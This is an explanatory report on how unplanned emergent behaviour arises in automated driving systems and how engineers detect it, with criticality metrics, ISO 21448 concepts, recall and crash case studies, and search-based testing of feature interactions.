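# Unplanned emergent behaviour of automated driving systems in critical situations, and how to detect it

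## How an automated driving system works and when a situation is critical

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a human driving. Robotaxi companies in the United States now carry paying passengers in ADS-driven cars with nobody behind the wheel. In a dangerous moment, an ADS can respond in a way that its developers neither specified nor foresaw, even when every component works. It may brake hard for something harmless, or pull over into the path of an ambulance. Engineers call behaviour emergent when it comes from the interaction of a system's parts, or of the system with its surroundings, and not from one part alone. They look for unplanned, dangerous emergent behaviour with hazard analysis, simulation, track tests and monitoring of cars in traffic. These methods all require an understanding of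 how the car turns sensor readings into actions such as braking.

### From sensor to brake

Suppose a van has broken down in the lane, 30 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). In the classical design, data about the van pass through a fixed sequence of programs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this design as a pipeline of separate modules.

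The system first senses its surroundings. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo explains that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras supply colour and writing, such as traffic lights and street signs, and radar supplies speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. A localisation module compares the readings with a map to work out where the car is. The perception module then picks the van out of the data, assigns it to a class (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and so on) and tracks it over time to estimate its position and velocity.

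Prediction takes those tracks and forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds. For a van at zero speed, the obvious forecast is that it will stay where it is. The planner then chooses the vehicle's next path and speed. It can brake behind the van, or steer around it if the next lane is free. Control converts the chosen path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes, and the cycle starts again with new sensor data.

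An error early in this chain carries through to the later stages. If perception classifies the van as a sign above the road, the car will hit the van even if the planner works flawlessly.

Sometimes the system cannot continue, for example because ice has covered a sensor. It then needs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safer state, typically a stop. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) calls that end state a minimal risk condition. Some risk remains, since a car that stops in a live traffic lane is a hazard to other vehicles.

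The levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineers' association, differ largely in who is responsible for this fallback. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver watches the road and must step in. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, and a user has to be ready to take over when it reaches its limits. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback itself. Only systems at Level 3 and above count as an ADS here, because at Level 2 a human still does part of the driving.

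Each of these levels applies only within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for. An ODD can be narrow. For example, Tesla's robotaxis mostly keep to low-speed routes within marked-off parts of cities and avoid most highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), which relays reporting by the trade site Electrek.

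### One trained network instead of many modules

The modular design makes near misses easier to investigate. After a near miss with a van, an engineer can check whether the perception module reported the van and, if it did, look for the reason the planner did not respond to it. The design's weakness, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, is that people have to write rules for each rare situation, and the "long tail" of such situations has no end.

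An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one neural network that maps sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and acceleration. Developers train the whole network together by comparing its output with the desired driving and passing the error back through every layer to adjust the parameters. They don't have to define intermediate results such as "van". Training usually has two phases. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the actions of competent human drivers. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward safe and smooth outcomes in rare or simulated situations that the human recordings hardly contain.

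Nebot and Berrio Perez see it as a strength that large networks of this kind show emergent behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed, such as suitable responses to construction zones and emergency vehicles. They may well be right, though the evidence they cite is early. But unsuitable responses can also emerge without being programmed, and training can go wrong in ways of its own.

Both of the best-known American robotaxi operators have moved away from the textbook pipeline. Tesla went furthest. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network that turns camera images into vehicle controls. Waymo uses a hybrid design. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), it trains its model end to end, but the model also produces explicit objects, road features and predictions that other software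 can inspect. A separate onboard layer then checks each path the model proposes. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, with hard limits from physics and traffic law, so its behaviour also needs testing.

How much this difference matters is disputed. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* stresses that both companies train end to end. That is true, but it leaves out the inspectable outputs and the separate check. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He has a commercial reason to say so, as Axios notes that the industry standards Waymo wants favour its own head start. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies betting on the pure end-to-end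 approach.

Both designs carry passengers without a driver in late 2026. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, and it reports more than 200 million driverless miles. Tesla opened public rides in its Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September and in Dallas in November (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). The company claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving. UA.News relayed Tesla's figure of just under 2 million miles without driver supervision at the end of September. Customers' own Teslas still require a supervising driver, so they are Level 2 cars no matter how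 much of the trip the software handles.

### Measuring how critical a situation is

A critical situation is one in which harm is likely unless someone acts soon. Engineers need numerical measures to find such situations in millions of miles of data. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews dozens of these measures, and much of the later discussion relies on two of them.

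Time to collision is the time until two road users touch if both carry on as predicted. With constant speeds in a single lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. Hayward introduced it in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) says it is still the most widely used measure of criticality.

Required deceleration is the minimum constant braking rate that would avoid the collision. A car braking at rate *a* from speed *v* travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If a stationary obstacle is a distance *d* ahead, the required deceleration is therefore v²/(2d).

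For the car and the broken-down van, time to collision is 30/15 = 2 seconds and required deceleration is 15²/(2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s², which is firm braking but well within a car's ability. Every moment of delay changes both numbers:

| Delay before braking | Remaining gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 2.0 s | 3.75 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 22.5 m | 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² |
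| 1.0 s | 15 m | 1.0 s | 7.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 7.5 m | 0.5 s | 15 m/s² |

Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt allow a deceleration of about 8 to 10 m/s². At 8 m/s² the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so braking alone can avoid the van only if it begins within a little over one second of the start. Westhofen and colleagues formalise this deadline as the time to brake, with a matching time to steer. Once the deadlines for all available manoeuvres have passed, a collision is unavoidable, and only the way it happens can still change.

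Two situations with the same time to collision can require different braking. For a stationary obstacle, the required deceleration equals the speed divided by twice the time to collision. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres from the obstacle, has 2 seconds to collision and must brake at 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop. A slower car with the same 2 seconds could brake more gently, but a test that flags everything below a fixed time to collision would treat the two cases alike.

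Time to collision and required deceleration can also fail to show danger. If one car follows another with a 10-metre gap and both are travelling at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and no deceleration is required, although the follower would have almost no margin if the leader braked. The time headway, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, does show the danger because it is only a third of a second.

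Crossing traffic is harder to assess. Westhofen and colleagues show that the usual calculation of time to collision, which treats each vehicle as a point moving at constant velocity, returns infinity in many scenes at intersections. It registers a collision only if both points reach the crossing at the same instant. If a cyclist will clear the car's path 0.3 seconds before the car arrives, the calculation forecasts no collision, although a wobble could cause one. The post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it, captures this near miss, but in its basic form it is available only after both have passed.

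A vehicle cannot compute a criticality measure for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, because the calculation needs the pedestrian's position and the sensors cannot detect it. More generally, ISO's definition of a scene describes what a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". In a simulation, the tester can still compute the measure because they placed the pedestrian and know the position. On the road, a log can show no sign of danger until the pedestrian steps out.

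Time to collision and required deceleration also don't measure how bad the outcome would be. Both are the same for a cardboard box and a child at the same distance.

### How developers validate a system

ISO defines validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that a system will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. A criterion might be a maximum rate of accidents per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. Engineers then set a target they can test, such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of a certain number of hours.

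Before there is a car to drive, engineers generally start by analysing what could go wrong with the design. They then run simulations, using either the driving software alone or the real onboard computer connected to a virtual road. They also test the real vehicle with staged hazards on a test track and in real traffic on public roads, where it usually has a safety driver at first. ISO gives these methods as examples without requiring a particular order, and in practice developers go back and forth between them. Monitoring continues after release.

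Each stage can miss some problems. A simulation can safely repeat a fatal crash ten thousand times, but its results are only as accurate as its models of sensors and people. Waymo warns against relying on replayed recordings, in which the surrounding traffic moves as it did originally, whatever the automated car now does. If the car brakes for the van, the driver behind cannot react. Closed-loop simulation, in which the vehicle's actions change what happens next, at least allows that interaction. Road driving involves real traffic, but the rare combinations that matter most may not occur for millions of miles.

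### Danger when nothing is broken

Car makers had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, long before robotaxis. It covers faults such as a failed radar, a short circuit or a programming error. It is based on the assumption that the function itself is safe as long as the electronics carry it out correctly. That assumption works reasonably well for an airbag.

A machine that has to interpret a street can be dangerous even when nothing in it has failed. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The camera works and the software runs as programmed, but the car behind may still run into the braking car. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), it became clear during the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 that an approach built around failures needed a complement.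 A preliminary version of ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), appeared in 2019, and the full standard followed in 2022.

In ISO 21448 terms, the emergency brake has a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can cause danger even though nothing is broken. The triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, here whatever made that sign look like a car. The standard also covers insufficiencies that are harmless until they coincide with one in another component, a case close to emergence.

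Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarise how the standard sorts scenarios, meaning described sequences of traffic events, into four areas. With the broken-down van as an invented illustration, they look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Low sun behind a white van blinds the camera, and engineers have documented it | A van in daylight on a dry road, tested many times |
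| **Unknown** | A combination of van, shadow and roadside worker that nobody has tried and the system handles badly | Untried combinations that the system would handle well |

Developers are supposed to assess the known hazardous scenarios one by one and reduce their risk by changing the function. For the unknown hazardous scenarios, they need a test strategy that makes a sufficiently low remaining risk credible, which requires a statistical argument about scenarios nobody has seen. When testing finds one of these scenarios, it becomes known, but developers still have to reduce its risk. Reichenbächer and colleagues also repeat the standard's caution that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it rather than their risk, since a single common scenario can carry more risk than a thousand very rare ones.

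The scheme is weakest at measuring the unknown part. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how large the set of hazardous scenarios is. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes the standard for presuming that developers can write specifications complete enough to remove unreasonable risk before deployment. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, doubt that anyone can foresee every situation in open traffic, whether or not the system uses machine learning. They conclude that developers must keep watching vehicles in the field and, in severe cases, be prepared to ground the fleet. A dangerous response that arises from an unforeseen interaction belongs to the unknown hazardous area until somebody finds it in simulation or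 on the road.

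## What counts as unplanned emergent behaviour

When an automated car does something dangerous and no part has failed, the right repair depends on the cause. If the camera cannot pick out a white van against low sun, a better camera or more training data may help. But two functions can each work well alone and still put the car in danger when they act together. Improving each function may not remove that danger, and testing each one alone will not reveal it. Most engineers would call only the interaction between the two functions emergent, but they define the word in several ways, and some definitions depend on what the designers expected.

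### Competing definitions

Moylan (2020), in *Never feed it after midnight*, classifies the emergent behaviour of vehicles using a scheme by Scott Page, who studies complex systems. Simple emergence occurs in systems that are not complex. For example, an aircraft flies because its wings, engine and controls work together, and engineers can predict that it will. Page suggests that this is the only predictable kind. Weak emergence is behaviour that the designers expect and want, or at least allow for, but could not have worked out from the individual parts. Moylan's example is a traffic jam that forms although no car has broken down and nothing blocks the road. Strong emergence is behaviour that nobody expects until it appears in a simulation, in a test or on the road. Moylan thinks it is most likely where a vehicle interacts with things its designers do not control, such as other road users.

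The trouble with this scheme is that the difference between weak and strong emergence lies in the designers' heads. The same jam is weak emergence for a traffic engineer and strong emergence for a car maker who never thought about jams. (Philosophers often use "strong emergence" for something more radical, a property that no knowledge of the parts could explain even in principle. Nobody needs to claim that about a car.)

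Computer scientists had the same worry earlier. Mogul's 2006 paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* described emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that is not easy to predict from the components. Mogul warned that unwanted cases would become more common as software became more complex, interconnected and widely distributed. In a familiar example, a server goes down briefly, and thousands of computers then try to reconnect at once and bring it down again, although every machine is following its instructions.

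*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) uses a stricter criterion, calling a system complex if it shows behaviour that nobody would predict even from knowledge of the parts *and their interactions*. Taken literally, this would exclude many cases that matter for cars, since a clash between two functions often looks obvious once someone writes both down and works through the scene. The paper's definition of a systemic failure is easier to use. It covers any failure of the whole system that comes from interactions between its components, or between the system and its environment, whether or not the failure was predictable.

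Burton and McDermid help explain why developers miss such behaviour. They distinguish several kinds of uncertainty, which the broken-down van from the previous section can illustrate. Specification uncertainty arises if nobody has decided how long the car should wait behind the van before crossing a solid line to pass. Technical uncertainty arises if perception sometimes detects the van late for reasons the engineers can't identify. Assurance uncertainty concerns the safety argument, for example whether the tests included enough stranded vans to support any conclusion. The worst case is ontological uncertainty, in which the developers don't know that their model lacks something relevant.

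They also describe a "semantic gap" between what developers intend and what they specify. For example, the developers may intend the car to pass the van when that is safe, but specify that it may pass when the next lane is free for 50 metres. If a cyclist is about to swing out around the same van, the lane can still be free, so the specification allows the car to pass even though it is unsafe.

Burton and McDermid's account covers machine learning only for specific tasks within a system and explicitly excludes end-to-end designs. This limit matters more now than it did in 2023. Waymo and Tesla both train end to end today, so anyone who applies the account to their cars is extending it.

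### Is "emergent" just another word for "unexpected"?

A sceptic can say that behaviour meets these definitions only because engineers did not look hard enough for it. Investigators usually find an ordinary explanation for an emergent failure afterwards, so the label seems to describe what the engineers did not know at the time. A company could also use the label as an excuse, because calling a crash emergent suggests that nobody could have foreseen it.

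In *Emergent Misbehavior* (2013), the computer scientist John Rushby asks whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected, and answers "probably the latter". He adds that qualities count as emergent only until someone learns to explain them. Still, he thinks it may be useful in sufficiently complicated settings to treat these failures as different in kind from the usual ones.

The best reason to agree with him is that predictability depends on the model an analyst uses, and studying the wrong model more closely does not help. For example, a line of cars might be travelling at 10 m/s, with each car overreacting slightly to the one in front. When the leader's speed dips by 1 m/s, the first follower's dips by 1.1 m/s, the next one's by 1.21 m/s, and the *n*-th follower's by 1.1ⁿ m/s. The tenth follower slows by 2.6 m/s. For the twenty-fifth, the formula gives 10.8 m/s, which is more than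 its speed, so it stops. An engineer who tests one leader and one follower will measure a 10% overshoot and probably pass the car. Repeating that test a million times will not reveal the jam that even a crude model of 25 cars would show.

Moylan cites Mogul's practical advice to study a system wider than the one being designed. That wider system has no natural boundary, since developers could extend it from the line of cars to other makers' cars, traffic lights, police officers, weather and whatever else the vehicle may meet. They have to stop somewhere, and some behaviour will depend on what they leave out.

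Being unexpected is not a property of the car. A traffic jam that comes from the interaction of cars is emergent whether or not anyone has predicted or explained it. Whether it was unplanned is a separate question, which depends on what the developers decided and wrote down beforehand. A behaviour can be both unplanned and emergent even if a competent team should have found it, so describing it that way does not excuse the developers for missing it.

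### A test with three questions

That separation leads to a working test for any surprising behaviour:

1. Was a component outside its specification?
2. Was the behaviour specified, or foreseen and accepted?
3. Does the behaviour need an interaction to occur?

It is unplanned emergent behaviour if the answers are no, no and yes. The van again provides invented examples:

| What happens at the van | Component outside its specification? | Specified, or foreseen and accepted? | Needs an interaction? | Classification |
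|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radar has failed and the car brakes late | Yes | – | – | Fault |
| A passenger pulls the emergency stop as a joke and the car halts in the live lane | No, but a person broke the rules of use | – | – | Misuse |
| A worker jumps out from behind the van; the car brakes as hard as it can and still touches him | No | Yes | – | Rare scene handled as designed |
| Perception takes the van's white side for sky and the car does not brake | No | No | No | Plain functional insufficiency |
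| One function starts to pass the van, another cancels the move whenever a car approaches from behind, and the two alternate until it is too late to stop | No | No | Yes | Unplanned emergent behaviour |

Each question in the table is harder to answer than it looks. Specifications for perception are often statistical. A module that has to detect 99.9% of vehicles within 50 metres can miss one van and still meet its specification, so the miss counts as an insufficiency. A fault may also be present without having caused the behaviour, so an investigator needs to ask whether the behaviour would have occurred without it. A single end-to-end network has hardly any separate components to check, but it can still interact with other road users and with the software around it.

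People who help to operate the vehicle also count as components. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises a case from Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. The agent's wrong answer is enough to explain the event without emergence.

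According to Burton and McDermid, ISO 21448 covers misuse that a developer can foresee, so calling a failure misuse doesn't release the developer from responsibility. They also describe failures in which a driver and the automation make conflicting decisions because they represent the situation differently. If the driver followed the instructions but the display misled them, such a failure is an interaction, not misuse.

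To establish what the developers planned, an investigator needs design documents and hazard analyses from before the event. Developers can know about a behaviour without having planned it. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 9 November 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a query into that remedy. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. By then Waymo knew about the behaviour, but it had tried to remove it rather than accept it, so the later incidents still count as unplanned, whatever their cause turns out to be.

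The question about interaction should be read narrowly, because everything a car does depends on its surroundings. Low sun that blinds a camera does not count, because it only exposes the limit of one function. An interaction counts here if the behaviour requires at least two elements that are each acceptable alone, such as two functions in the car, or the car and a driver who reacts to it. The coinciding insufficiencies in ISO 21448 also count. Under that standard, the vehicle as a whole still has a functional insufficiency in these cases, which is why the table calls the single-function case "plain". Proving that each element is necessary generally takes experiments that change one element at a time, which the section on test results covers.

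An unplanned behaviour can be harmless, since none of the three questions concerns harm. Moylan stresses that good engineers exploit emergence, as in flight. Developers who find an unplanned behaviour can examine it and decide to keep it, and from then on it is foreseen and accepted. That decision is much harder to defend when the behaviour determines who gets hurt in an unavoidable collision.

### The cars that slowed for a flood and drove on

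On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, and nobody was injured. Waymo's account to the regulator is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). There the company describes the defect in one sentence: on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially impassable flooded lane. The recall, which became public in May, covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. (An American recall can consist of a software update, so a recalled car need not leave the road.)

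A failed part is an unlikely explanation, because the car detected the water and a defect in every vehicle points to the shared design. But a programming error would also be in every vehicle, and it would count as a fault. The cause field in the recall report is blank.

It is also unclear what Waymo had planned. Slowing down and driving on is the right response to a puddle, and the developers may have specified it for water of uncertain depth. If so, the car followed a bad specification. Waymo did not accept the result, since its safety board decided on a recall four days later. *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*, a post on the blog Off the Kuff that reproduces a news report, calls this the second recent case in San Antonio of a Waymo car struggling with floodwater, so flooding itself was no surprise. But the earlier case doesn't show that anyone had foreseen this particular response.

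The most interesting detail is the restriction to higher-speed roads. At least three explanations would fit it:

- The software may contain a preference against stopping in fast traffic, where a stationary car invites a rear-end collision, and this preference may have outweighed the response to the flood. Each would be reasonable alone, and the danger would come from their combination.
- The car may judge depth less well when it approaches quickly, which would be a limit of perception.
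- The developers may have written the rule to stop for floods with slow streets in mind and never extended it.

The behaviour would be emergent only if it came from a conflict with a preference against stopping. That explanation is plausible but a guess. If the software has such a preference, Waymo could check by replaying the approach in closed-loop simulation with it switched off. If the car then stopped, the conflict would be the likely cause.

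A car that drives through too much water may float away, but a rule to stop for all standing water would not solve the problem, because the stopped car would become an obstacle. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* describes a Waymo car that blocked traffic in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

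Waymo's interim remedy does not show what caused the behaviour. On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. Moylan lists narrowing the ODD as a way to limit emergent behaviour, but it works just as well against a weak sensor. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still in development, and it required an amended report describing that remedy. No such report seems to have become public since. For now, the evidence supports calling the behaviour a probable functional insufficiency, but emergence is unproven.

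Other recall reports differ in how much they reveal. In the school-bus case, covered by NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo pointed to features meant to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, so an interaction is a documented possibility. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo attributes this to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first cause would suggest an interaction and the second would be a plain insufficiency, so readers cannot classify the defect from this account.

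### The collision in Santa Monica

The other case had a worse outcome but is a weaker candidate for emergence. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary facts published in March by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

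Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo as saying that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report calls that comparison difficult to verify because Waymo released no video. The NTSB has video and confirms the 17 mph speed and the braking, but its preliminary report gives no speed at impact.

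If Waymo's figures are right, the braking was good. At a constant deceleration *a*, a car that slows from *v*₀ to *v*₁ covers a distance of (*v*₀² − *v*₁²)/(2*a*). With 8 m/s², as in the van example, the Waymo car braked over about 3.2 metres and the model's human driver over about 1.2 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2-metre difference in roughly a quarter of a second, and it is entirely believable that a human would need that much longer to react.

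However, the comparison seems to take the 17 mph as given, and rough arithmetic on Waymo's rounded numbers suggests that driving one or two miles per hour slower could have prevented the contact. Braking reduced the car's squared speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253 mph² before it reached the girl. With the same braking from the same point, a car arriving at 15 mph would have had only 15² = 225 mph² to lose, so it would have stopped short of her. The same is true of any speed up to √253, or about 15.9 mph.

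The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. A car travelling at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, which is long enough to speed up gently from 15 mph, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the car exceeded 15 mph inside the zone.

There is no public sign of a failed component, and emergency braking for a pedestrian is surely specified behaviour that needs no unusual interaction. If Waymo had also considered how fast its cars should pass a queue of vehicles outside a school and settled on something like 17 mph, the car handled a rare scene as designed, though critics could argue that the design accepts too much risk. If the software took no account of the school run once the 15 mph zone ended, the car had an ordinary functional insufficiency. The behaviour would be emergent only if something like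 a rule for slowing near schools existed and another function overrode it, and nobody has published evidence of that.

NHTSA is asking about this gap. It opened an investigation with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and what behaviour Waymo intended in and around school zones. The public copy of Waymo's reply, posted by NHTSA, shows no answer to a request for the ODD in each area and the number of trips through school zones.

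The NTSB wrote in its preliminary report on the Waymo crash near Grant Elementary that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page lists the case as ongoing. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* wrongly presents the report as a conclusion that the car did not behave recklessly. Neither agency appears to have published a final finding, so Waymo's intended speed for that street, which would settle whether the collision was planned behaviour, is still not public.

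## Interactions between functions inside one vehicle

A team that builds an automatic emergency braking system specifies how early the system must detect an obstacle, how hard it must brake and how often it may brake unnecessarily. Another team writes a similar specification for cruise control. Each team largely assumes that the rest of the car will behave as expected, so both functions can meet their specifications and still endanger the car when they operate together.

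Engineers call it a feature interaction when one function changes the behaviour of another. Many are harmless or even wanted. Dangerous ones tend to arise when two functions command the same brake or steering, when one module discards information that the next one needs, when a delay meant to prevent false alarms uses up the time needed to brake, or when a fallback manoeuvre is based on a wrong picture of the scene. The last three played a part in two crashes that were investigated in detail, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023. The Tempe car had a second braking system, which its developers had switched off to avoid a conflict between the two.

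### Two functions, one brake

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) give a simple example in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*. Cruise control matches the car's speed to that of the car ahead, and automated emergency braking stops the car for an obstacle. If cruise control commands a steady speed while emergency braking commands a full stop, and the cruise control command overrides the braking command, the car may crash.

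A brake can carry out only one command at a time, so some part of the software has to choose. This choice is called arbitration, and its simplest form is a fixed order of priority. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, print a simplified list of rules for a car with four functions. The software goes through the list at every time step, and the first rule whose condition holds decides which function controls the car:

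1. A collision is close in time, and the car has detected a pedestrian within a set distance: pedestrian protection.
2. A collision is close in time, and the car has detected an object but no pedestrian: emergency braking.
3. The car is slower than the car ahead: cruise control.
4. The car is above the speed limit and near the sign: sign recognition.
5. The car has detected a stop sign: sign recognition.

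Suppose the car follows a faster car towards a sign that lowers the limit to 50 km/h. Rule 3 applies, so the software never reaches rule 4. The car then drives past the sign above the limit, even though cruise control and sign recognition have both worked correctly.

Swapping rules 3 and 4 fixes this case but can create another problem. If the car ahead brakes just before the sign, sign recognition now has control and slows the car only as much as the new limit requires. Cruise control would brake harder to keep its distance, but its command has no effect, so the gap shrinks until emergency braking takes over.

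The conditions can also leave gaps between the rules. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s might be 20 metres from the broken-down van, with a worker standing in the lane just beyond it, 30 metres from the car. If the thresholds are 2 seconds and 25 metres, the van is 1.3 seconds away, which is within the time threshold. But the worker is too far away for rule 1, and rule 2 does not apply once the car has detected a pedestrian, so detecting the worker prevents the car from braking for the van. The full systems contain many more rules, so this gap is not a known defect of a real car, but it shows how easily a sensible-looking list of rules can fail.

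Some conflicts can't be resolved correctly by a fixed order of priority. At a light about to turn red, cruise control may command the car to follow the car ahead through while sign recognition commands it to stop. Stopping from 15 m/s within 20 metres requires a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², which the car can achieve but the driver behind may not. The right choice depends on speed, distance, weather and following traffic, so engineers attach conditions to the priorities and the list of rules grows. Each system in the 2020 study had 204 rules.

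A car could instead always apply the strongest braking command. That would resolve every conflict in this section's examples, but the car would also brake for every false alarm from any of its functions. If four functions each brake needlessly once in 10,000 km, independently of one another, the car brakes needlessly about once in 2,500 km.

Developers can also avoid a conflict by disabling one of the functions. Uber's test car in Tempe was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not assign priority if it received commands from both.

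That solution removed a second safeguard. Volvo simulated the fatal crash with its own emergency braking switched on, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the function could handle pedestrians.

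Wrong priorities are not confined to older designs. Waymo's freeway recall, for example, lists a wrongly prioritised hazard as one possible cause.

### Experiments that looked for conflicts

The 2018 study tested two versions of a partial self-driving system from IEE, a Luxembourg company that employed one of the co-authors. Both versions had the four functions named above, but the engineers had given them different rules for resolving known conflicts. The researchers ran the software models in closed-loop simulation with one car ahead, one pedestrian and one traffic sign. Each test specified the starting positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction and one of ten fog levels.

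An evolutionary search varied these values and kept the tests that came closest to a target. The researchers compared three targets. The simplest was to run every branch of the arbitration software at least once, a common goal in software testing. For the second, the car also had to break a safety requirement, such as not hitting the pedestrian. The third, the researchers' own, added an unsafe override, in which the arbitration software replaced a function's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking.

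This target divided the search into stages. Each test received a score between 3 and 0 for a given branch and requirement. A score above 2 meant that the branch had not run. Between 2 and 1, the branch had run without an unsafe override, and between 1 and 0, there was an unsafe override but no violation of the requirement. A score of 0 meant that the branch had run with both an unsafe override and a violation. The score also fell gradually within each band, so the search could detect whether a change had brought the car closer to an accident.

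A violation counted as an interaction failure only if the responsible function met its requirement when it ran alone in the same test. If pedestrian protection also hit the pedestrian without the other functions, the fault lay in pedestrian protection. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found in a 12-hour run, over 20 runs for each combination:

| Target of the search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
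|---|---|---|
| Run every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Run every branch and break a requirement | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The same, with an unsafe override | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches ran every branch of the arbitration software. A developer who stopped testing at full branch coverage would therefore have missed more than 90% of the failures that the best search found in version 1. A branch can run correctly many times and fail only under specific conditions, such as when a pedestrian arrives at a particular moment in fog.

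The paper's claim that these failures were real faults has some support, but only from a small sample. The researchers chose four failures at random and showed them to IEE's engineers, who agreed that all four came from interactions, had not known about them and could see how to change the rules. Running a function alone is also an imperfect control, because it can change the encounter being tested. Without cruise control, for example, the car may travel at a different speed and reach the crossing before the pedestrian does, so the failure can disappear simply because the two no longer meet.

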